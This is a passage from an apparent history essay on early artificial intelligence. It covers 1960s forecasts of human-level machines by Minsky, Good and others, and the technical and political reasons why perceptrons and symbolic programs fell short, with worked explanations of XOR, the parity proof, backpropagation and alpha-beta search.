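In 1961 Minsky said that machines "may" surpass people within his generation's lifetime, and that he believed Simon and his colleagues agreed. In 1964, according to Burck, he predicted that in thirty years computers would be smarter than people in many ways, though only after very smart men had worked very long hours. He thought researchers might have a machine capable of a reasonable conversation in ten years, in five if they worked hard, or never if they loafed.

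The forecast about conversation is almost impossible to refute, because anyone can blame a delay on too little work. His 1967 forecast did not depend on how much work was done. He was "convinced" that within a generation few areas of intellect would remain beyond machines. That allowed for some exceptions, but machines of the late 1990s were not close to fulfilling the forecast.

Minsky's 1964 estimate of thirty years and his 1967 estimate of a generation point to about the same date. His expectations therefore seem to have been fairly stable in the 1960s, although he became more confident about them.

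### The *Life* article of 1970

The forecast that people most often hold against Minsky gave a much shorter time. Darrach (1970), in *Shaky, the first electronic person*, quoted him as promising a machine within three to eight years that would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. It would then start to educate itself, reach genius level in a few months, and soon afterwards have incalculable powers.

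Some evidence supports Darrach's account. Minsky was a known optimist, and Darrach reported opposing views. He wrote that other AI researchers found the timetable somewhat wishful and often asked for 15 years instead, and that many computer scientists regarded talk of independent machines as "cybernetic hoopla".

The case against him is stronger. According to two histories of AI that Muehlhauser cites, Minsky vehemently denied the quotation and wrote a rebuttal. He did this when he saw the article, years before the forecast could fail, so he was not simply disowning a prediction that had turned out wrong.

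Bert Raphael, whom Darrach names as one of the heads of the robot project, later said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. He also disputed its opening scene, in which the robot rolls down a corridor at about four miles an hour, looks in at each open door and finds a platform with a block on it. It then pushes a ramp against the platform, drives up and shoves the block off. Raphael said that his team was changing computer systems throughout Darrach's time there and never demonstrated anything to him. According to another history that Muehlhauser quotes, the robot could barely manage a straight corridor.

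Raphael and Minsky both had reasons to protect the field's reputation, and Muehlhauser did not find a copy of Minsky's rebuttal. But anyone can check some of Darrach's mistakes. He misspelled the robot Shakey's name as "Shaky" and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

The timetable also does not fit Minsky's earlier estimate of about thirty years. He would have had to cut it to between three and eight while his own work was showing how much remained to be done. Darrach himself reports that Minsky and Seymour Papert had just begun a two-year attempt to make a computer understand nursery rhymes. Papert said it took a page of instructions to tell the machine that when Mary had a little lamb, she didn't have it for lunch. Given these difficulties, Minsky was unlikely to promise a machine that could read Shakespeare by 1973.

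In an interview published in 1997, Minsky said that Darrach had made the quotation up, and that at the time he had agreed with McCarthy's estimate of "four to four hundred years". This recollection is also somewhat doubtful. Muehlhauser found no record of Minsky endorsing that range before 1981, and Minsky had been "convinced" in 1967 that a generation was enough, which is inconsistent with his holding so wide a range in 1970. He most likely still expected to wait a few decades in 1970. The *Life* quotation is therefore poor evidence of his views, and even less reliable as a guide to the field's.

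### McCarthy's ten-year goal

According to a 1988 book by the roboticist Hans Moravec, McCarthy started Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the aim of having a fully intelligent machine within ten years, which Moravec thought had seemed plausible at the time. Muehlhauser quotes no statement by McCarthy from 1963 that confirms this account. Even if McCarthy had this goal, he may not have expected to achieve it on time.

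By 1977 McCarthy was saying that AI needed conceptual breakthroughs. He asked for "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and guessed that it would take between five and 500 years. At a conference in 2006 he said that the Dartmouth workshop had disappointed him mainly because AI was harder than he and his colleagues had thought. Muehlhauser guesses from this that McCarthy began with expectations much like Simon's and Minsky's. That is plausible, but the ten-year figure depends on Moravec's account.

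### I. J. Good and the artificial brain

Irving John Good, a British mathematician and cryptologist, put dates on his guesses more often than the others did, and he wrote the most about perceptrons. On 17 December 1958 he gave a lecture at an IBM laboratory, and IBM published it as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). In it he noted that most work on intelligent machines had gone into programs rather than imitating the brain, but he thought it might be possible to copy the brain's structure without understanding it.

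Good saw a case for wiring such a machine at random. A large enough random network will contain every smaller network that anyone might need, whereas an economical design might leave some out. He was less impressed by Rosenblatt's mathematics. He had heard that Rosenblatt told a symposium his new work replaced his old work and was also incorrect. Good concluded that one had to judge the perceptron by experiments, which as far as he knew nobody had properly reported yet.

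He guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½, which gives a range of about 13 to 30 years, or 1972 to 1989. The guess assumed that such a brain would be built within 100 years, which he thought more likely than not. If he gave that assumption a probability of 60%, for example, he cannot have given an artificial brain by 1989 a probability higher than 60%, so quoting only the 20 years overstates his confidence.

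Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, guessed that machines would reach human-level intelligence in 1978. He again thought that programming might not be enough and that the machine might need partly random networks like those of the brain. People would train it like a baby, first by demonstration, reward and punishment, and later also by talking to it. He referred to Rosenblatt's papers and suggested that the solution might be to combine such networks with an ordinary computer, which placed him in neither camp. His guess is the closest known link between perceptrons and a date for human-level intelligence, but it was not Rosenblatt's guess, and it concerned a machine that nobody had designed.

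Good based his optimism partly on evolution. A human baby is the product of billions of years of it, but our ancestors had human form for only the last million or so. He inferred that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's intelligence would then cost many times more, and one with a baby Newton's only slightly more than that. People could educate this machine, teach it how it worked, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Science would then advance explosively. Good guessed 1978 for "all this", so the machine with a baby's mind would have had to come some years earlier.

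The lizard was a good example because computers in 1962 could play draughts, which no lizard can, but nobody could build an artificial lizard. This should have made Good more cautious about the date. If evolution needed nearly all its time to reach the lizard stage, the hardest part probably still lay ahead, and Good gave no reason to think that engineers would finish it in 16 years. The time evolution took may also be a poor guide to what engineers find difficult.

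Good put the cost at about $500 million (10^8.7 dollars), give or take a factor of ten. He estimated that the cerebral cortex has ten billion nerve cells with perhaps 100 dendrites each, the branches through which cells receive signals, for a total of a trillion dendrites at a twentieth of a cent each. Burck cited a far more discouraging estimate in *Fortune*: at 5 cents per cell and 1 cent per connection, a copy of the brain would cost more than $1 quintillion. But he also gave the brain ten billion cells with an average of 100 connections, and at those prices the total is about $10.5 billion. The published figure is too high by a factor of about 100 million, which makes Good's estimate the better guide to cost.

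Good admitted that he might be wrong and that machines might reach a ceiling, where they would be merely "fantastically useful" for finding information and similar tasks. But he thought it more likely than not that no such ceiling existed.

Good made his best-known forecast in *Speculations concerning the first ultraintelligent machine*, an article that bibliographies date to 1965 or 1966. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses the intellectual activities of any human, however clever, in the twentieth century. He based the article on talks from October 1962, so he probably held this view at about the same time as he guessed 1978. The two are compatible, because a person whose best guess is 1978 can be only moderately confident about 2000. He again started from the brain. He thought that designers would need to understand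 more about the brain, human thought or both, and he developed a modified version of Hebb's theory that groups of nerve cells working together store what we know.

In 1962, I. J. Good thought the intelligence explosion was 16 years away. In 1970 he moved the date of the ultraintelligent machine to about 1994, plus or minus ten years, which was then 24 years away.

### Shannon, Pierce and Licklider

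At the 1961 panel discussion, Claude Shannon described a chart on which his friend Ed Moore had arranged computer scientists by how much they thought computers resembled the brain. It ranged from people who saw computers as glorified slide rules to people who felt that computers already did something close to thinking. Moore had put Shannon slightly past the centre, towards the second group. Shannon placed Pierce, the sceptical research director from Bell Laboratories, close to the middle.

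Shannon expected electronic parts to become much smaller within a decade, so he thought the obstacle would be design rather than hardware. The machine would have to work like the brain, where many parts perform a function together and no single part has a simple job. He warned that people might find such a machine very difficult to invent. In 1963 he compared AI research to drilling for oil, with "many dry holes, a few gushers, but mostly unfinished drilling". He also wrote that the problem of machines becoming smarter than people and starting to take over was a long way in the future, if people ever had to face it at all.

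Muehlhauser concludes that Shannon did not think human-level machine intelligence was plausible within the next few decades. But Mitchell's essay quotes Shannon, also in 1961, as confidently expecting something close to the robot of science fiction in 10 or 15 years. He may have imagined a machine that could see and move about without having a human mind, or he may have changed his view or simply been less careful when he spoke about robots. He was certainly more cautious than Simon about programs, but we can't call him consistently sceptical about dates.

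Pierce gave no date. He told the panel he did not know what was going to happen, and he complained about the tendency to discuss things in the future that nobody can prove will not happen. His complaint resembles Bellman's joke about negative predictions, and it applies well to Minsky's bets on the IBM 704, which Minsky could never lose because he had set no deadline. Pierce's replies show that an intelligent outsider could hear the optimists' best arguments in 1961 and remain unconvinced, though they do not show that human-level machines were far away.

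The psychologist and computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider wanted people and computers to work as partners. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, published in 1960, he observed that in many automated systems, people remained mainly to do what engineers had found infeasible to automate. In his proposed partnership, people would set the goals and judge the results, while computers did the routine work in between.

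Licklider had to explain why anyone should build a partnership between people and computers if machines would soon think for themselves. In an answer that Muehlhauser quotes, he cited a study group on the future needs of the Air Force, which had estimated that machines alone could not do much thinking or problem solving of military significance before 1980. Licklider reckoned this left five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, but added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500".

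The Air Force group gave the same year as Simon, but it predicted only that machines would do a good deal of thinking of military significance, while Simon predicted that they would be able to do any work a man can do. Licklider's own range is so wide that it is hardly a forecast. His plan did not need one, because he expected the years of partnership between people and computers to be intellectually the most creative in history, however many there were.

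Burck found similar caution among other researchers. Arthur Samuel, who wrote the checkers program, thought that in about twenty years business people might discuss problems with computers almost as they did with employees. But he thought the chance of building a reasonable facsimile of the brain's connections was about the same as the chance of every American having a heart attack on the same night. John Kelly of Bell Laboratories and Oliver Selfridge of MIT compared AI researchers to pioneers at the edge of a new continent who had tested their axes on twigs. They saw nothing that made the journey impossible, but they did not know how wide the continent was.

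### The survey of 1972

Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, published the earliest known survey on the question in 1973. In 1972, sixty-seven British and American computer scientists had estimated when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. According to Muehlhauser, 27% said in 20 years or less, 32% said in 20 to 50 years, and 42% said in more than 50 years. (The figures add up to 101% because of rounding.)

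About a quarter of these people expected human-level machines by 1992, roughly within a generation. The median answer was between 1992 and 2022, and the most common choice was the longest wait. If researchers had held the same views ten years earlier, Simon and Minsky would have been in a minority even among their colleagues.

But the survey is weak evidence about the early 1960s. By 1972 the respondents could have known of the 1966 report on machine translation and Minsky and Papert's 1969 book on the limits of perceptrons. They could also see that no computer had become chess champion. Some had probably pushed their estimates later as a result, so a survey in 1962 might have found more optimists. However, the respondents worked "in, or close to" machine intelligence, and those who were only close to it may have doubted the optimists all along.

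The percentages also don't show how uncertain each respondent was. The organisers do not seem to have asked for confidence levels, so someone who thought 1990 and 2060 about equally likely still had to choose one answer. Muehlhauser knows of no other expert survey on this question until 2005.

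## Why perceptrons fell short

By 1970 no perceptron could translate or reason as Rosenblatt had expected, and most of the leading American groups had moved on to other work. Two of the three main groups had stopped about three years before the publication of Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* (1969), which is popularly blamed for the decline. In the popular account, the book proved that perceptrons could not compute a simple logical function called exclusive-or, and researchers and funders then gave up. The proofs are correct, but Bottou (2017), in his foreword to a reissue, is right to doubt this account when he writes that the book "supposedly extinguished" perceptron research. Other possible explanations are that nobody knew how to train a network with several layers, that computers were too slow, or that rivals and funders turned against the field.

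### Exclusive-or

The exclusive-or of two inputs is 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a single threshold unit receives the inputs directly, with weights *w*₁ and *w*₂. It outputs 1 if the weighted sum is above a threshold θ (theta), and 0 otherwise. To compute exclusive-or, the weights and threshold would have to meet four conditions.

| Inputs | Right answer | Condition |
|---|---|---|
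| 0 and 0 | 0 | θ is at least 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | *w*₂ is above θ |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | *w*₁ is above θ |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | *w*₁ + *w*₂ is not above θ |

The second and third conditions imply that *w*₁ + *w*₂ is greater than 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ is also greater than θ. This contradicts the fourth condition, so no weights satisfy all four. If the four cases are drawn as the corners of a square, each class occupies two diagonally opposite corners, and no straight line can separate the classes.

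Adding an inner unit solves the problem. This unit receives both inputs with weights of 1 and has a threshold of 1.5, so it fires only when both inputs are 1. The output unit also receives both inputs with weights of 1, but its threshold is 0.5, and it receives the inner unit's signal with a weight of −2.

| Inputs | Inner unit | Sum at the output unit | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
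| 0 and 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | 0 |

The inner unit does the same job as one of Rosenblatt's association units. A perceptron with three association units, one that fires for the first input, one for the second and one for both together, can therefore compute exclusive-or. Because a solution exists, the convergence theorem guarantees that the error-correction procedure will find suitable weights. The claim that perceptrons cannot compute exclusive-or is true only of machines without suitable association units. Seising's history of fuzzy sets misstates the underlying limit, which is that a threshold unit fails on classes that are *not* linearly separable.

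Researchers already knew about these limits before 1969. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, a doctoral thesis based partly on interviews with the researchers, quotes a 1961 review by J. K. Hawkins that used exclusive-or as its example. Hawkins called the limits of single-layer networks "extremely severe", because the share of logical functions they can compute shrinks rapidly as the number of inputs grows. A threshold unit can compute 14 of the 16 functions of two inputs, 104 of the 256 functions of three, and only 1,882 of the 65,536 functions of four. Hawkins thought adding layers was the most attractive remedy, but wrote that nobody had found a general way to train the inner ones. When the book appeared, researchers had known for eight years about both the exclusive-or problem, which the lecture slides *Limitations & Breakthroughs* call "the XOR crisis",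 and a hand-made solution to it.

### What Minsky and Papert proved

Minsky and Papert studied a much more powerful machine than a single threshold unit. Their perceptron could have any number of association units, and each unit could compute any function of the image points it depended on. But they limited how much of the image each unit could depend on. Without such a limit there would be nothing to prove, because a single association unit could compute the answer and the response unit would only have to pass it on.

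A *predicate* is a yes-or-no question about an image, such as whether it shows a circle. The *order* of a perceptron is the largest number of image points that any one of its association units depends on, and the order of a predicate is the lowest order of any perceptron that can compute it. Exclusive-or has order 2 because at least one unit has to depend on both inputs.

Some questions that look difficult have a low order, such as whether a figure is convex. A figure is convex if it contains every point on the line between any two of its points. A perceptron can check this with one unit for each set of three points in a line. The unit fires if the outer two points are in the figure and the middle one is not. If no unit fires, the figure is convex. The order is low because each unit depends on only three points, however large the image is.

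For other predicates, the order increases with the size of the image, so success on a small grid gives little reason to expect success on a large one. In the Mark I, each association unit could take input from at most 40 of the 400 light sensors.

### The parity proof

The parity predicate is true if the number of lit points is odd. With two points, it is exclusive-or. Minsky and Papert proved that its order equals the number of points in the image, so at least one association unit has to depend on all of them. The proof has four steps:

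1. Suppose that a perceptron of order *k* computes parity for *n* points. Replace each association unit with *masks*, which are units that fire if every point in a given set is lit. This is always possible. For example, a unit that fires when exactly one of two points *p* and *q* is lit is equivalent to *p* + *q* − 2*pq*, where *pq* is a mask for both points. No mask needs more than *k* points.
2. Parity depends on how many points are lit, not on which ones. The machine would therefore still be right if someone shuffled the points. Average its weights over all possible shuffles. The averaged machine is also right, and all its masks of the same size have the same weight.
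3. If *m* points are lit, the number of masks of size *j* that fire is the number of ways to choose *j* points from *m*. This is a polynomial in *m* of degree *j*. The machine's total sum is therefore a polynomial in *m* of degree at most *k*.
4. The sum has to be above the threshold when *m* is 1, 3, 5 and so on, but not when *m* is 0, 2, 4 and so on. Between 0 and *n* it crosses the threshold *n* times. A polynomial of degree *k* can do this at most *k* times, so *k* is at least *n*.

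A perceptron can still compute parity if its units may depend on the whole image. The first unit fires if at least one point is lit, the second if at least two are lit, and so on, and the units' weights alternate between +1 and −1. If seven points are lit, the first seven units fire and their weights sum to 1, while if eight are lit, the sum is 0. For an image of 400 points, 400 units are enough, and the Mark I had 512. But each unit would need 400 connections instead of 40, and a designer would have to choose the thresholds, because random wiring would hardly ever produce such a set of units.

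### Connected figures

Minsky and Papert also asked whether a perceptron can tell if a figure is in one piece. They first considered machines in which each association unit depends only on points inside a small circle.

Three long horizontal lines lie one above the other. At the left end, a short link joins the middle line to either the top line or the bottom one, and a second link does the same at the right end. If both links go up, the bottom line is disconnected, and if both go down, the top line is. The whole figure is connected only if one link goes up and the other goes down, so testing whether it is connected means computing the exclusive-or of the two links' directions.

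If the lines are long enough, no unit depends on both ends. The machine's sum then consists of a part from the left end, a part from the right end and a part that never changes. When both links are up, the figure is in two pieces, so the sum must not be above the threshold. Moving either link down on its own connects the figure, so it must raise the sum above the threshold. If both links move down, the sum increases by both amounts and is still above the threshold, but the figure is in two pieces again. The machine therefore gets at least one of the four figures wrong, whatever its weights and however many units it has.

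Minsky and Papert then extended the result to units that depend on a limited number of points anywhere in the image. On a grid of 100 by 100 points whose opposite edges join up, some units have to depend on many hundreds of points. An ordinary computer can use a simple routine to check whether a figure is in one piece. It marks a lit point, then its lit neighbours, then their lit neighbours, and so on until it finds no more. If any lit point remains unmarked, the figure is in more than one piece.

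Minsky and Papert also objected to how people used the convergence theorem. A machine with a finite number of settings could find a solution by trying them all, so they thought the important question was how fast it learned. They showed that for some predicates, the learning time grows faster than exponentially with the number of points. The weights can also become very large. In one solution for parity that uses masks, the masks for single points have a weight of 1, those for pairs −2 and those for triples 4. With 20 points, the largest mask has a weight of −524,288, which no simple analogue part could store accurately alongside a weight of 1.

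They objected to giving a difficult problem to a machine whose units nobody had chosen for that problem, not to learning machines in general. They praised Samuel's checkers program, whose weights applied to properties that suited the game.

### What the theorems left open

Rosenblatt's colleague H. D. Block replied in 1970 that people are bad at these tasks too. Nobody can see whether the number of dots in a newspaper photograph is odd or even. The cover of *Perceptrons* showed two spiral-like patterns, only one of them connected, and readers can hardly tell which by looking. Rosenblatt was trying to approximate human perception, so Block did not count such failures against him.

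This is a good defence of the perceptron as a model of what people see at a glance, but a weaker one of it as a route to a thinking machine. A person who cannot see the answer can count the dots or trace the line with a finger, but a simple perceptron could not work through a problem in steps. Rosenblatt had taken the difficulty more seriously than Block did. In 1962 he called separating a figure from its background and recognising abstract relations "the most baffling impediments" to progress towards abstract thinking.

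Block also replied that no perceptron enthusiast regarded the simple machine as the final design. Rosenblatt's group was more interested in networks with several layers, connections within layers and feedback. Bernard Widrow, an engineer at Stanford who led another of the main groups, told Olazaran that the book's proofs were "pretty much irrelevant" to the more complicated networks he had been working on.

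Minsky and Papert had no theorem that ruled out multilayer networks. They offered an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile" and said that confirming or rejecting it was an important research problem. Anyone who cited *Perceptrons* as proof that all neural networks were hopeless mistook this opinion for a theorem.

They left the question less open in a 1971 report to their funders. They wrote that almost nothing was known about what networks with an inner layer of threshold units could compute, but that they believed such a machine could do little more than a perceptron of low order. Parity was already an exception, because 400 inner threshold units can compute it for 400 points and no perceptron of low order can.

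### Why more layers did not help at the time

A network with an inner layer is useful only if someone can find good weights for it. A person can work out the weights for exclusive-or, but nobody knows what the inner units should respond to when the task is reading handwritten letters. Rosenblatt's random wiring avoided this problem, but the machine then depended on getting the right units by chance.

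Training the inner units is harder because the teacher supplies only the right answer for the whole machine. If the machine wrongly answers "square", the sum at the response unit was too high, but it is not clear which of several hundred inner units should have behaved differently.

With hard thresholds, changing an inner weight slightly usually doesn't show whether the change is in the right direction. Suppose an inner unit has a threshold of 1.5 and its sum is 0.9. If someone raises a weight so that the sum becomes 1.0, the unit still doesn't fire and the machine's answer stays the same. The unit switches on only when the sum passes 1.5. The gradient, which measures how fast the error changes as a weight changes, is therefore zero almost everywhere and does not exist at the jump, so it can't be used to find better weights.

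Rosenblatt worked on this problem in his 1962 book, where he studied perceptrons with two layers of association units. Units in the first layer that respond to the same feature in different places can all activate one unit in the second, so the machine can recognise the feature wherever it appears. He also described a procedure he called "back-propagating error correction", which passed corrections from the response units back towards the sensors and made some of the changes to the inner connections at random. Unlike the later backpropagation algorithm, it did not use a gradient. He still listed an efficient training scheme for the inner connections among the book's unsolved problems.

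Widrow, an engineer, and his student Marcian Hoff had developed the least-mean-squares (LMS) algorithm, which trains a single unit by adjusting its weights according to how far the sum is from the desired value. In 1962 Widrow proposed a method for networks with two adjustable layers. It corrected a wrong answer by changing as few inner units as possible, and changed the outer layer only if no combination of inner changes worked. He reported success with three inner units and one outer unit, but could not train larger networks. He told Olazaran that his group had "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded", except when the second layer was fixed and they knew what it did.

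The third group, at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), had built a learning machine called Minos. Nils Nilsson, a member of the group, wrote in 1965 that no efficient procedure existed for adjusting both layers of such a machine at once. Charles Rosen, who also worked on Minos, recalled that everybody knew about the problem and that the group never solved it.

Some researchers outside the United States did train networks with several layers. *Historical Context and Timeline*, a chapter of an online textbook, mentions Ivakhnenko and Lapa in 1965 and Shun'ichi Amari in 1967. But the American groups with perceptron machines either did not know of this work or did not see how to use it.

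### How backpropagation removed the obstacle

Backpropagation trains the inner layers by replacing the hard threshold with a smooth curve. A common choice is an S-shaped function that turns a unit's sum *s* into the output

1/(1 + *e*⁻ˢ)

The output is close to 0 when the sum is very negative, 0.5 when it is zero, and close to 1 when it is very positive. A small change in any weight now changes the final answer slightly, so one can calculate whether the change helps.

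Let *o* be the network's output, *t* the correct answer, *h*ⱼ the output of inner unit *j*, and *w*ⱼ the weight from this unit to the output unit. For an output *o*, the slope of the S-shaped curve is *o*(1 − *o*). If the error is half the square of *o* − *t*, the error signal at the output unit is

δ = (*o* − *t*) × *o*(1 − *o*)

The procedure then passes this signal back through the weight *w*ⱼ to find how much inner unit *j* contributed to the error:

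δⱼ = δ × *w*ⱼ × *h*ⱼ(1 − *h*ⱼ)

Each weight decreases in proportion to the error signal of the unit it leads to, multiplied by the signal that came through it.

Suppose the output is 0.8 and should have been 0. Then δ is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128. If an inner unit outputs 0.6 and connects to the output unit with a weight of 2, its error signal is 0.128 × 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or about 0.061. The inner unit pushed the output too high, so the weights that carried active signals into it should go down a little. With a hard threshold, both slopes would be zero, and so would both error signals. In a deeper network, the same calculation continues backwards layer by layer.

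The mathematics is mainly the chain rule of calculus, which was centuries old. Widrow had part of the solution, because the LMS algorithm measures the error in the sum before the threshold, where the error changes smoothly. But adding layers of plain sums achieves nothing, since a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum. The inner units need a function that is smooth but not a plain sum, such as an S-shaped curve.

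In *The Backstory of Backpropagation* (2023), Yuxi Liu argues that backpropagation met resistance for 20 years because researchers assumed that nerve cells either fire or don't, aimed to build logical circuits, and feared getting stuck at solutions that are only locally best. He also blames bad luck. The first two reasons fit a field that had begun with McCulloch and Pitts's model of all-or-nothing nerve cells. Liu thinks that Paul Werbos, who described backpropagation in his 1974 dissertation, has the best claim to have invented it. The method became widely known only in 1986, through the work of David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams.

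Backpropagation did not refute any of Minsky and Papert's theorems. A trained network can compute parity because its inner units may depend on every point, which the parity theorem's condition excludes. Backpropagation also lacks a guarantee like the perceptron convergence theorem, since it can stop at weights that no small change improves. In a 1988 epilogue, Minsky and Papert pointed to this weakness and argued that little of significance had changed since 1969. They expected networks trained this way to fail on large problems, but later networks succeeded. They were also wrong that many-layered machines would be sterile.

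### Whether the computers were fast enough

Even with backpropagation, researchers in the 1960s would have had very little computing power. In a discussion on the web forum LessWrong of another essay by Liu, *The Perceptron Controversy*, a computer engineer argued that neural networks would have been unaffordable 20 years earlier. An ordinary computer reuses one small arithmetic circuit, and a short program can process a lot of data. A neural network must use all its weights for every answer, so it needs a lot of hardware or a lot of time.

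Another participant disagreed, citing TD-Gammon, a 1990s program that learned to play backgammon with a fairly small network. Training it took about 2 × 10¹³ arithmetic operations, which the participant estimated $10,000 worth of hardware could have done in about a day in 1970. The estimate assumes that a dollar bought a million operations a second. At that price the training would have taken about half an hour, not a day, and the price is far too low for 1970. An IBM 704, at 40,000 instructions a second, would have needed about 16 years even if every operation took only one instruction.

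The participant also suggested a special machine made from magnetic parts like those in SRI's second Minos. It could have finished in two or three days if it had updated 10,000 weights 10,000 times a second. Nobody had designed such a machine, and building 10,000 circuits to work in parallel would have been expensive.

Slow computers might therefore have kept a training method from leading to impressive applications in the 1960s, but they do not explain why Widrow and SRI had no such method, because a 704 was fast enough to test backpropagation on exclusive-or. Liu combines the two explanations, arguing that the field died in the 1960s because its networks could not grow and revived in the 1980s when backpropagation allowed them to.

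### The campaign against the perceptron

In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, Olazaran (1996) argues that people came to believe Minsky and Papert had shown neural networks to be a dead end because symbolic AI was gaining authority. He thinks technical explanations like those above leave out the most important part. In his view, scientists can always interpret a result in more than one way, so evidence alone does not end a dispute. One side wins by gathering more allies, money and convincing arguments, and people afterwards see its position as having been technically superior all along.

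Minsky did campaign against perceptrons. He and Rosenblatt had attended the same high school in New York, and in the late 1950s and early 1960s they argued fiercely at conferences, which some of their colleagues watched for entertainment. Minsky had already argued in his survey *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* that randomly wired networks would probably never recognise the class of figures with two separate parts. After Papert arrived at MIT in 1963, he and Minsky set out to prove such claims.

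Minsky told Olazaran that neural-network researchers had been trying to get money for bigger machines although their work did not seem to be progressing. Papert admitted in 1988 that there had been "some hostility" behind the research, and that he and Minsky had wanted to stop what they saw as a waste of money and effort. Their book *Perceptrons* dismisses most earlier writing on the subject as "without scientific value". Rosen suspected that Minsky was also upset to see a newcomer become famous in a field that Minsky had abandoned.

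Papert was ironic about his reputation as a villain. In his 1988 essay, available from Daily Papert as *One AI or Many?*, he wrote that the standard history of neural networks cast him in a romantic, fairy-tale-like story about two sister sciences, one natural and one artificial.

Minsky and Papert's hostility to Rosenblatt does not affect whether their parity theorem is true, because they proved it. Their motives matter more for their judgement that networks with several layers were sterile, because it rested on their authority and happened to favour their own side in a competition for money.

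Minsky and Papert could fairly reply that progress had slowed before they published anything. They wrote that perhaps a hundred groups had experimented with perceptrons, with generally disappointing results. The machines, they wrote, did well on very simple problems, got much worse as the tasks became harder, and usually improved little when made bigger. Minsky and Papert were opponents of perceptrons, but the people who had built the machines gave much the same account. Rosen recalled that it was "getting harder to do a little more each time", and Nilsson thought his group had gone about as far as it could.

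Olazaran answers that Minsky's arguments had been circulating since the late 1950s and had done damage long before 1969. His interviewees confirmed that they had an effect. However, Widrow said he left the field mainly because he had failed to train more than one layer, and he did not say that Minsky had persuaded him or that his money had run out. The lack of a training method is therefore the best explanation for his departure, and probably an important part of the explanation for SRI's.

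### Where the people and the money went

Widrow gave up on networks of learning machines but kept working on individual ones, which had more promise. In the mid-1960s his group began to use the LMS algorithm successfully in antennas that learn to suppress interference. Engineers at Bell Laboratories used the same approach to remove distortion and echoes from telephone lines, and adaptive filters of this kind later became standard in modems. Each filter was in effect a single artificial neuron without a threshold.

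At SRI, money for Minos ran out in about 1966, and the group turned to the symbolic robot Shakey. It hired Bert Raphael, a former student of Minsky, to teach the group LISP. Rosen said it took one and a half to two years to persuade the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) to pay for the robot, partly because some people there disliked perceptrons and knew the group had worked on them. His account is evidence that prejudice against neural networks affected funding decisions, although the group had already decided to stop working on them.

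Rosenblatt carried on, and in the mid-1960s he was planning a much larger perceptron called Tobermory, after a talking cat in a short story by Saki. It was supposed to see, hear and speak, so that it could notice a mouse running across the room and say what it was. He never found enough money to build it. The Office of Naval Research usually gave grants of $40,000 or $50,000, whereas ARPA could give hundreds of thousands or even millions. Marvin Denicoff, who worked at the naval office, told Olazaran that Rosenblatt never attracted that kind of money because he did not offer a large practical benefit, and that he had failed to raise larger sums well before *Perceptrons* appeared. Marshall Yovits, who had funded the early work, doubted that more money would have helped, because he thought a large machine would have been pointless with the electronics of the time.

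Politics also hindered perceptron research. Rosenblatt had been involved in the peace movement during the Korean War and never received a security clearance, but the Navy still funded him. Federal spending on science grew much more slowly from about 1965. The Mansfield Amendment to the defence budget for 1970 required military research to show direct relevance to a military need. Richard O'Brien, the head of Rosenblatt's division at Cornell University, said in 1971 that Rosenblatt had received hundreds of thousands of dollars a year until the amendment made the money disappear. This is hard to reconcile with Denicoff's figures. Rosenblatt was also studying memory in rats, and O'Brien may have been counting grants for that work. In any case, the amendment came too late to explain why the Stanford groups left in the mid-1960s.

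The shortage of money had its greatest effect afterwards. A few more well-funded groups in the 1970s might have noticed Amari's work or Werbos's dissertation, or found the method themselves, since it needed no new mathematics. Nobody can know how much sooner this would have happened, and computers would still have been slow. But Widrow and SRI had left the field, and no strong group remained to test Minsky and Papert's guess about networks with several layers. Rosenblatt drowned in a boating accident in Chesapeake Bay in July 1971, on his 43rd birthday. Olazaran found it very difficult to discover what Rosenblatt had thought of Minsky and Papert's book.

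## Why symbolic programs fell short

Symbolic programs outlasted the perceptron, but in 1970 they were still far from human-level intelligence. Their makers and critics disagreed about the reason. The possible explanations were that the programs had to search through too many possibilities, that they lacked ordinary knowledge of the world, that computers were too small, or that people don't think by following rules, in which case the whole approach was mistaken. Each explanation fits some tasks better than others. Search was the main obstacle in chess, and faster machines eventually overcame it. Translation programs mainly lacked knowledge, and a faster machine running the same kind of program would have made the same mistakes.

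### Combinatorial explosion

In a typical chess position, a player can choose among about 35 legal moves. A program that looks one turn ahead (one move by one player) has 35 positions to examine, and one that looks two turns ahead has 35 × 35, or 1,225. Looking ten turns ahead, which is only five moves by each player, gives 35¹⁰, or about 2.8 × 10¹⁵. A computer that examines a million positions a second would need about 87 years to examine them all.

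This exponential growth is called combinatorial explosion, and it limits the benefit of faster hardware. A computer a thousand times faster could look only about two turns further ahead in the same time.

A method called alpha–beta pruning skips much of the search without changing the result. Suppose, as in the earlier example of Samuel's checkers program, that the opponent's replies to one move lead to positions worth 6 and −2, and the replies to another lead to positions worth 4 and 3. The program examines the second move first and finds that it guarantees at least 3. It then turns to the first move and finds the reply worth −2. The opponent can hold the first move to −2 or less, so the program rejects it without examining the other reply. It examines three positions instead of four.

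The saving depends on the order in which the program tries the moves. If it always happens to try the best one first, with *b* moves per turn and an even number of turns *d*, it examines

2*b*^(*d*/2) − 1

positions. In the small example, *b* and *d* are both 2, which gives 3. For chess at ten turns, the formula gives about 10⁸ positions, so a search of 87 years shrinks to less than two minutes. But the growth is still exponential. At twenty turns, even ideal pruning would leave about 175 years of work. Real programs also save less than this, because a program that always knew the best move would not need to search.

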